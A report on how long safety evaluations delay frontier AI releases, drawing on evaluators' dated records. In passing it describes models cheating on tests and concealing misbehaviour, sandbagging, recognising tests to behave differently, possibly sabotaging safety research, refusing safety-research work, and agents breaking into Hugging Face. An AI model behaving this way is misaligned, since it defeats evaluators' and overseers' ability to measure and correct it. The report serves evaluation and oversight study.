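# How long safety evaluations delay the release of AI models, and when the delay is justified

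## What has to happen between a trained model and its release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at the time of its release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models. After training a model and before releasing it, a company has its own staff, and usually some outsiders, run safety evaluations. These test what harm the model could do or help someone do, how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a released model, such as trained refusals, classifiers that catch misuse, monitoring and account checks. The company then analyzes the results, writes a report and decides whether to release the model.

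These steps take time, and customers may have to wait for them. If the review finds nothing alarming, it is fair to ask what the wait achieved. That depends on which steps held up the launch, because a review can include a month of testing without delaying the release.

### The steps in order

The table gives the usual order. In practice several steps run side by side, and a surprise in one sends people back to another.

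| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The developer's evaluation team | Scores on dangerous skills, next to those of experts or older models |
| Tests of behaviour | The developer's alignment researchers | Findings on deception, sabotage and cheating |
| Safeguard tests | The developer's safeguards staff | Rates at which harmful requests get through |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists, in-house or on contract | Concrete cases of harm they could elicit |
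| External evaluation | Independent testers and government institutes | A separate report, sometimes public |
| Analysis against risk thresholds | The evaluation team, sometimes with internal reviewers | A written judgement on each threshold |
| System card | The developer | A public account of the tests and results |
| Decision | Senior executives | Release, limited release or hold |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of capability tests that its member companies use. A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough to release, mostly on automated benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for a particular skill that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon.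 In a threat simulation, people use harmless substitutes to work through a long part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model helps. Simulations require so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release, to gauge risk across the field. For a modest upgrade, comparing the new model with an older one is often enough.

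Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) includes among them a test of monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. Behaviour also affects capability scores. When a model scores low, evaluators have to work out whether it lacks the skill, refused the question or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging).

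Safeguard tests measure how often harmful requests get past the protections that users will face. Red-teamers, who are specialists in fields such as virology or hacking, work by hand, trying any route they can think of to elicit harmful behavior from the model. Automated tests run faster, but the Forum notes that they often give only partial insight into what a model can do. Unlike a fixed set of questions, an expert can follow up on a half-useful answer.

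Evaluators outside the developer depend on it for access to a model before release. The research nonprofit METR labels each model evaluation it lists as either a partnership or done with no company involvement. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, as partnerships, and DeepSeek-R1 and a later batch of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done with no company involvement. Without the company's help, METR could test only models that were already public.

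OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four firms deeper access. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data, as each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but objects that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, mostly on training and internal use, so this work is not tied to the schedule of any one launch.

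To interpret the scores, evaluators compare them with risk thresholds written down beforehand. These are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards. The Forum considers this one of the most challenging parts of evaluation, because someone has to decide which score would mean the model really lowers the barriers to harm. Evaluators often use human experts as the baseline. If a novice with the model still performs well below expert level on the key tasks, evaluators can infer that the barrier remains. Their report may give margins of error and note where they could have failed to draw out the model's best performance.

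The developer publishes the model with a system card that describes the tests and their results. People other than the testers usually decide whether to release the model. The Forum describes this separation as a way to let technical staff judge safety without direct pressure from the project, while a named executive takes responsibility for the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then advises the leadership. The executives can release the model, give only selected users access to it or its riskiest functions (a limited release), or hold it back.

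Outsiders cannot always tell who fills these roles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A thorough review tests the model both with and without its protections. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing both versions. The paper's "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing. Often no such model exists at any point in training, because developers train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so someone has to build a "helpful-only" version. This work needs to be planned for, since the evaluation team cannot begin the pre-mitigation tests without that version.

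Testing the model without its safeguards matters because attackers can sometimes bypass them. They can trick the model into answering (a jailbreak), retrain it through a fine-tuning service until it stops refusing, or steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Tests without safeguards estimate what these attackers could do, while tests with safeguards estimate what someone can do through the ordinary product. Both estimates are lower bounds, because testers may not draw out everything the model can do and new jailbreaks keep appearing after the tests end.

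Bowen and colleagues work through the four possible combinations:

- **No dangerous capability, strong refusals.** The model is probably safe to offer as a service and even to publish for download, since breaking the safeguards gains an attacker little.
- **No dangerous capability, weak refusals.** The developer may still be able to release this model, but it needs better safeguards before a more capable successor arrives.
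- **Dangerous capability, strong refusals.** A restricted service may be acceptable. Publishing the weights is not, and the developer has to protect them from theft.
- **Dangerous capability, weak refusals.** The developer has to strengthen the safeguards before any kind of deployment.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues tried the scheme on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as requests from someone building a chemical weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly, so neither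 measure alone is enough to tell the three models apart. The team chose its cut-offs (60% for knowledge, 20% for compliance) arbitrarily and presented the exercise as a demonstration. All four models are long out of date, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

If the stripped model clearly lacks a dangerous capability, poor refusals in that area are only a weak reason not to release this model. Bowen and colleagues still want the refusals tested, because the developer will probably rely on similar safeguards for its next model. That is a good reason to run the test, though it does less to justify delaying this release until the test is finished.

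### What developers have committed themselves to

Most of these steps appear in some form in frontier safety frameworks, documents describing how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve of these frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and eight set conditions under which the company would stop a deployment. Developers have since rewritten several of the frameworks, including the two best known.

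Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis for a release if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

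Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a previous commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy firmly commits Anthropic to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause.

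Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has said it will publish its findings with each frontier release. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version an improvement but still not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that safeguards work. This matters for delay because, without a stated level of assurance, neither staff nor outsiders can tell when testing is finished.

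Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. In the breach that July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation even earlier, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run and so before there is a finished model to release.

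### Clean results and "cannot rule out"

A clean result means that the model reaches no risk threshold and evaluators find no skill or behaviour that requires stronger safeguards than those already in place. The model may still be harmful. For example, it may have the same dangerous skills as its predecessor and be released with the same safeguards.

In a hypothetical example, a developer writes down before testing that it will require stronger safeguards if a model correctly answers 60% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, about what specialists manage. Model A scores 35%, give or take 5 points, and better prompting barely raises its score. If the tests of behaviour also find nothing, the result is clean. Model B scores 55%, give or take 6 points, and its score was still rising when the testers ran out of time. B's measured score is also below the threshold, but the developer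 cannot rule out that B belongs above it, so the result is not clean.

OpenAI faced a real case of this in August 2026 with a model called Astra. Its framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule this level out. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended monitoring to all of the model's agentic uses and stepped up the testing of its safeguards. Twenty-five days later, with more evidence, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

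It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on that judgement alone. The determination formally favoured release, but it was much less secure than model A's 35%.

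### Testing window, processing time and release delay

The testing window is the number of days a tester has access to the model. Processing time runs from the end of testing to the release decision and is spent on analysis, the written report and sign-off. Release delay is how many days later the model ships than it would have without the review.

People often treat the testing window as if it were the delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers get the model on day 0, test for 30 days and need 4 more for processing, so that the decision falls on day 34. Meanwhile other staff are adding server capacity, fixing bugs and writing documentation, and they finish on day 36. The review took 34 days and the release delay is zero. Now suppose that nobody arranged the testers' access in time and they start on day 14. The same review ends on day 48 and the release slips by 12 days, although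 nobody tested for longer. For a review with a clean result,

release delay = max(0, *s* + *T* + *P* − *L*),

where *s* is the day testing starts, *T* the testing window, *P* the processing time and *L* the day on which everything else is ready.

How early *s* can fall depends on which version of the model the testers need. The Forum advises testing the model that will ship or one very similar to it. Some developers are experimenting with testing earlier checkpoints and using automated checks to confirm that later training has not changed the model too much, but the Forum does not yet consider these methods reliable. So some of the testing tends to happen shortly before launch, when little other work remains to be done alongside it.

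OpenAI concedes in its November account that its newer requirements slow releases. The same account also describes pauses in training and models that OpenAI held back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, so the concession doesn't show how much a review that finds no problems delays a release.

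## How long a clean result takes to become a release

Developers rarely publish when they finished their own safety tests or when an executive approved a release. But some outside testers publish when they got access to a model, and a few also publish when they finished testing or sent the developer their first findings. The time from those dates to the launch gives a rough idea of how long the last steps of a review take.

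### The dated record

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects such dates from system cards and evaluators' reports. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Miclchen advises readers who need verified information to check the original documents.

The original documents confirm the dates for two models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* says METR had access to that model for seven days, and METR says its access began a week before release. METR also published an almost daily log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) gives the launch date. The testing dates below for o1-preview, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the four Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 come only from miclchen's list. The two newest rows come from METR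 (2026), on GPT-5.6 Sol, and from the dated list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. An asterisk means the count starts from the tester's first findings instead of from the end of testing. A dash means these sources give no date to count from.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Testing window | End of testing to launch | First access to launch |
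|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 Sep | 3 days | 9 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | about a week | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 0 days | 7 days |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | three weeks from 10 Jul | 6 days* | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI | under a week, from 22 Sep | – | 7 days |
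| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | two weeks from 4 Nov | 5 days* | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 Nov | about 4 days | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | from 24 Jan, length not stated | – | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 Apr | about 14 days | about 21 days |
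| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 Jun 2026 (preview) | METR | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | METR | – | – | – |

Four of the six gaps between testing and launch fall between three and six days. The figure for GPT-5.5 is the least certain because it assumes a launch on 23 April, while miclchen gives only the month, so the gap could be anything up to 21 days. The gap for GPT-4.5 is close to zero because METR received the model seven days before launch and had it for seven days. OpenAI did not class GPT-4.5 as a frontier model, since it scored below some of the company's earlier models on most of the dangerous-capability tests, so reviewers had less to settle.

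The times in the last column are longer, from one to four weeks. They run from the day an outside tester first used some version of the model to the day the public could use it. Half of the eight cases took 11 days or less.

The record is less detailed after April 2026. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, but its summary doesn't include when the testing began or how long it took. METR reported on Claude Opus 5.5 on the day of the launch. Anthropic reports that it ran a one-week live bug bounty on Claude Opus 4.8 for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), and that UK AISI ran cyber tests on Opus 5. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI's Astra is not in the table because its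 result was not clean.

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, the day it published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and promised general access "in the coming weeks". It attributes the limited start to a request from the US government. The trade site Forkast dates the general launch to 9 July, 13 days later. Forkast also reports that the government cleared the model for public rollout on 26 June, which fits poorly with OpenAI's account from that day. Whatever the reason for the 13-day gap, it came after OpenAI had published its test results, so it would be a mistake to count it as time spent analysing tests.

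### One evaluation, day by day

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the most detailed of these records, and the result was about as clean as outside evaluations produce. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated about 2 hours 40 minutes for this model, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the new model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR also checked several ways it might have underestimated the model, and none changed its conclusion.

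| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR gets a version that shows the model's reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about training and safeguards |
| 7 | METR gets a second checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 | OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| 12 | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again |
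| 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 | OpenAI launches the model and METR publishes |

METR describes the evaluation as two weeks long, but everything in its report except a few results on the early checkpoint dates from after the warning on 12 November. METR then had two days before the preliminary report and seven before the launch.

The five days between the preliminary report and the launch are also hard to classify. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text, which METR understood as a check for confidential information. That review had more to do with publishing the text than with the release decision. Testing may have continued after the 14th. If it ran for two full weeks from 4 November, it ended on the 18th, one day before launch instead of five.

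### What the gap can and cannot measure

The gaps in the table are only a rough stand-in for processing time. They run from the end of one outsider's testing to the launch, and something other than processing may have held up the launch. In the notation of the previous section, a developer that waits for the tester's findings launches on day *L*, when everything else is ready, or on day *s* + *T* + *P*, when processing ends, whichever comes later. Subtracting the day on which testing ended gives

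gap = max(*P*, *L* − *s* − *T*).

The gap between a clean result and release is at least as long as staff need to analyse the results and sign off, and it may be much longer. Outsiders who see only the length of the gap can't tell how much of it was spent on that work. For example, two reviews could each have a gap of six days, but staff might need all six days in one, while in the other they finish in two and then wait four more for server capacity.

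The second kind is probably common, because OpenAI seems to have had launch dates in mind well before outside testing was over. On 11 April 2025 the press already knew that OpenAI hoped to release o3 the following week, and it did on the 16th. METR's reports on o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are all dated the day of the model's launch, which is very unlikely unless METR knew the dates in advance. When the launch date is set first, the gap mostly reflects how close to the launch the developer scheduled the testing.

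The formula also assumes that the developer waits, which isn't always true. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, more than a month after the model's launch, and its report on GPT-4o about twelve weeks after that model's launch. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its report on the risk of sabotage by the model five days later. These are publication dates, so the developers may have seen the findings earlier. Time spent writing a report after the launch doesn't add to the release delay.

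Several outside testers worked on versions that the public never got. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, SecureBio had two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That left the developer to test the final model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training and on early checkpoints, then again on the model it launched. So the last test before a release may be an internal one that outsiders can't date, and the time between that test and the release may be shorter than any interval in the table.

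The largest gap in the record is how long in-house testing takes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests on several snapshots taken during training, including "helpful-only" versions. One team writes a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a second team reviews and criticises it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on safeguards. Meanwhile, staff keep gathering evidence, consult outside experts and finish the report. Anthropic gives the order of these stages but not how long each took. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes much the same process and includes a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", so time was evidently short.

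Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not reach its next threshold for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but called that conclusion less clear than it would have liked. In a trial with experts, participants who used the model scored substantially higher than participants with earlier models, though they still made critical errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic still released the model about four days after UK AISI finished testing it. Its staff either made a difficult judgement very fast or, more likely, had been working on it while UK AISI was still testing.

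The table may also be skewed because Miclchen lists only models with a published testing duration, and many models had outside testing of unpublished length. The bias could run either way, since developers have more reason to publish a generous testing window than a short one, while evaluators given only three days have good reason to mention it.

### From six months to "just days"

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations, compared with six months for testers of GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testing periods were shorter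 than a week. The word "reckless" in its headline comes from a person who was testing OpenAI's models at the time.

OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the numbers. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company said that automation makes testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints instead of the models it released, and called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

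The figures of six months and a few days measure different things. The six months seem to cover a whole testing campaign. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, and its system card does not give the length of any one tester's access. Red-teamers similarly worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, using snapshots from different stages of training, and OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, while this testing was still under way. A campaign can last for months without delaying a release, because for much of that time the model is unfinished.

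"Just days" also does not describe every tester's time with o3, the model about to launch when the newspaper published its report. METR had 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, and three weeks by its own count. The newspaper's report could still be true if other testers, or OpenAI's own staff, had much less time. Its sources were anonymous and the summaries do not match them to particular tests, so it is impossible to tell how typical METR was.

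Following one tester at one company is a fairer way to look for a trend. METR's testing windows at OpenAI were six days for o1-preview, seven days for GPT-4.5, two or three weeks for o3, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so they grew in the months around the Financial Times report. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said her organisation had more access for GPT-5 than before and could therefore do a more meaningful evaluation.

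Anthropic has mostly given outside testers less time since late 2025. UK AISI had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and, ten weeks later, three working days for Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The window for CAISI, the American government's testing centre, stayed at one week for both Opus models.

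### What testers told Axios

By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they get far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios does not say which models these complaints concern, so they can't fill the empty cells in the table. They are consistent with the two windows of about a week or less for models released earlier that year: three working days for Opus 4.6 and eight days for GPT-5.5.

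Testers also told Axios that a day of access now buys less testing. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how such a cap can eat up a window. METR had 170 tasks and allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each attempt. One attempt at every task could therefore use up to

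170 × 32 million = 5.44 billion tokens.

With a hypothetical cap of one million tokens a minute, that would take almost four days, or seven and a half if a second tester used half of the same allowance. Most attempts would stop well short of the token limit, since METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, but METR also ran many tasks more than once. A single round of tests could easily fill a one-week window, leaving no time to repeat them if a bug turns up, as one did that November.

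Models that cheat on tests also take up testers' time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, which METR then checked by hand, finding 14 real cases of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An extra week of testing might have narrowed the range a little, but the model would have kept cheating on the same tasks.

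Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get little time because companies give them access voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", he said, which makes it awkward to insist on another week. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, would rather move outside testing into the training period, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. That would also make the release date depend less on how long testing takes.

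### Weeks or months

In the cases with known dates, models with clean results were released within weeks. Outside testers had each model for between three working days and three weeks, and the launch followed within days of their last test or first findings, or probably within two weeks for GPT-5.5. The longest time from first access to launch was four weeks, for GPT-5, to which METR had unusually good access. Testing of GPT-4 and GPT-4o lasted months, but much of it took place while the models were still changing.

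These figures come from companies in a hurry, so they show how quickly a review can end but give little evidence of how long it should last. Most of the windows are well short of the 20 business days that a European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluation methods.

The release delay itself must have been shorter than many of these intervals. METR received the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November, 12 days before the launch. Unless OpenAI had held the finished checkpoint for some time before sharing it, the review delayed the release by at most 12 days. The delay could have been zero if engineers spent those days fixing the bug and preparing the product. To narrow the range, OpenAI would have to publish the date when everything except the safety review was ready.

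## What a review of days can miss

Whether these windows were too short depends on what testers would have found with more time. The best way to find out would be to compare the findings on one model after a week with those after months of further testing. The public evidence is less complete than that, and the most frequently cited claim is one of the weakest.

### The claim about GPT-4

One unnamed person said that tests of GPT-4 had uncovered dangerous capabilities two months into the testing phase, according to Windows Central's summary of the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the article behind the "just days" dispute. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the same claim to "sources" in the plural. Neither summary names the capabilities or cites a document, so the claim may rest on one person's memory of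 events more than two years earlier.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the testers needed two months. They may not have looked at that area until then, or OpenAI may have given them a more capable version in the meantime. Evaluators today can also run existing tests on the first day. The claim makes it plausible that testers sometimes discover important things late, but is a poor guide to how long a review should last.

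### Three working days with Opus 4.6

The record for Claude Opus 4.6 is much better, because Anthropic's system card includes statements from the outside testers. UK AISI spent its three working days mainly testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when used inside an AI company. It found no sabotage on its set of tasks.

UK AISI also said it could not rule out that the model would sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. The institute tried a limited number of scenarios and did not test other ways the model could cause harm. Another week would have allowed more scenarios, but would have done little to detect a model that waits until it expects not to be caught.

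Three days were enough to measure common behaviours, such as refusing to help with safety research. Opus 4.6 refused in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic saw a similar improvement in its own tests.

Apollo Research got an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

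Apollo lacked suitable experiments for Opus 4.6, so this is not a warning about the model, and Apollo does not belong among the testers who found nothing. A few more days with the model would probably not have produced those experiments. Anthropic could have waited until they were ready, but Apollo did not say how long that would take, and the results might still have been inconclusive.

Cyber testing has a similar shortage. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored so high on all the company's current cyber evaluations that they could no longer track progress. Running them for longer would not help, and harder tests take money as well as time. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

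### Weak elicitation

Drawing out what a model can do is called "elicitation". On long tasks, it depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. None of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future scaffolds, but some thought a powerful enough scaffold would bring it close. A low score with an ordinary scaffold is therefore weak evidence that a model is below that threshold.

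Evaluators need time to try out scaffolds and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, and more time would have helped METR with both o1-preview and o3. After six days with o1-preview, METR reported that the model had not outperformed the best public model METR had tested, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. METR had two or three weeks with o3, which it still called relatively short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had tried only simple scaffolds and expected higher scores with more effort.

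Elicitation can be weak even without a launch deadline. METR spent roughly one workday eliciting the capabilities of each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, and warned that other scaffolds might work much better. Those models were already public, so no developer was rushing METR, but its staff had other work to do. A longer testing window only helps if the tester has enough staff to use it.

Haste can also make the tests less reliable. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A few more days would help here, because people would have time to read the code.

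### Limited access and earlier versions

When testers share a connection with a usage cap, extra days let them run more tests. Doubling the cap for one week gives them as many runs as a second week would, without delaying the launch. A developer has little reason to delay a release when allocating more computing power would solve the problem.

A longer review does not remove other limits on access. For its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any tool known to improve performance drastically. METR could have used the model for another month without learning whether either statement was true, because checking them would have required records from inside the company.

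Results from tests on an earlier version may also not hold for the model that is released. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1 and warned that an updated version might give different results. Starting earlier can make this worse, because testers then work on a version further from the final one. Extra days help only if some of them come after training ends, so that someone can repeat the most important tests on the final model. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

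Anthropic handles the problem differently in its tests of dangerous capabilities. Some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on biology and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work, so Anthropic assessed the model using scores from all the snapshots. This makes Anthropic less likely to underestimate what the released model can do. The method doesn't work as well for refusals, because a late change in training can weaken a refusal that every earlier snapshot gave.

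### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. UK AISI measured this in three Claude models:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that it is in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test when shown one test and one real conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

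Opus 4.6 was less likely than the older models to say it was being tested, but much better at recognising tests when asked. A tester who only counted such remarks would have wrongly concluded that it was worse at recognising tests. The count also depends heavily on the test, since Apollo found many such remarks from the same model in its own scenarios.

Running the same scenarios for another month would not solve this, because the model would still recognise them as tests. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals that accompany this recognition and then repeated some of its tests. It concluded that Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than the original results suggested if it were much less aware of being tested. That is fairly reassuring, but testers who can only send the model prompts cannot use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals.

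A model that recognises a test could also underperform on purpose. METR looked for this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by examining 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, using an automated monitor for some of them. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance. METR thought the model was unlikely to have sabotaged the tests but had no good way to rule it out. With more time, its staff could have read more transcripts, but that helps only if the model writes down what it intends to do.

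By June 2026 METR was arguing more broadly that traditional testing before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring of its own use of the model had caught relevant incidents. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It now proposes to study developers' internal incidents and whether training suppresses evidence of worse misalignment.

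### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. In the company's review, the offline evaluations, which staff run before users see a model, had generally looked good, including those of behaviour. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test had also seemed to like it.

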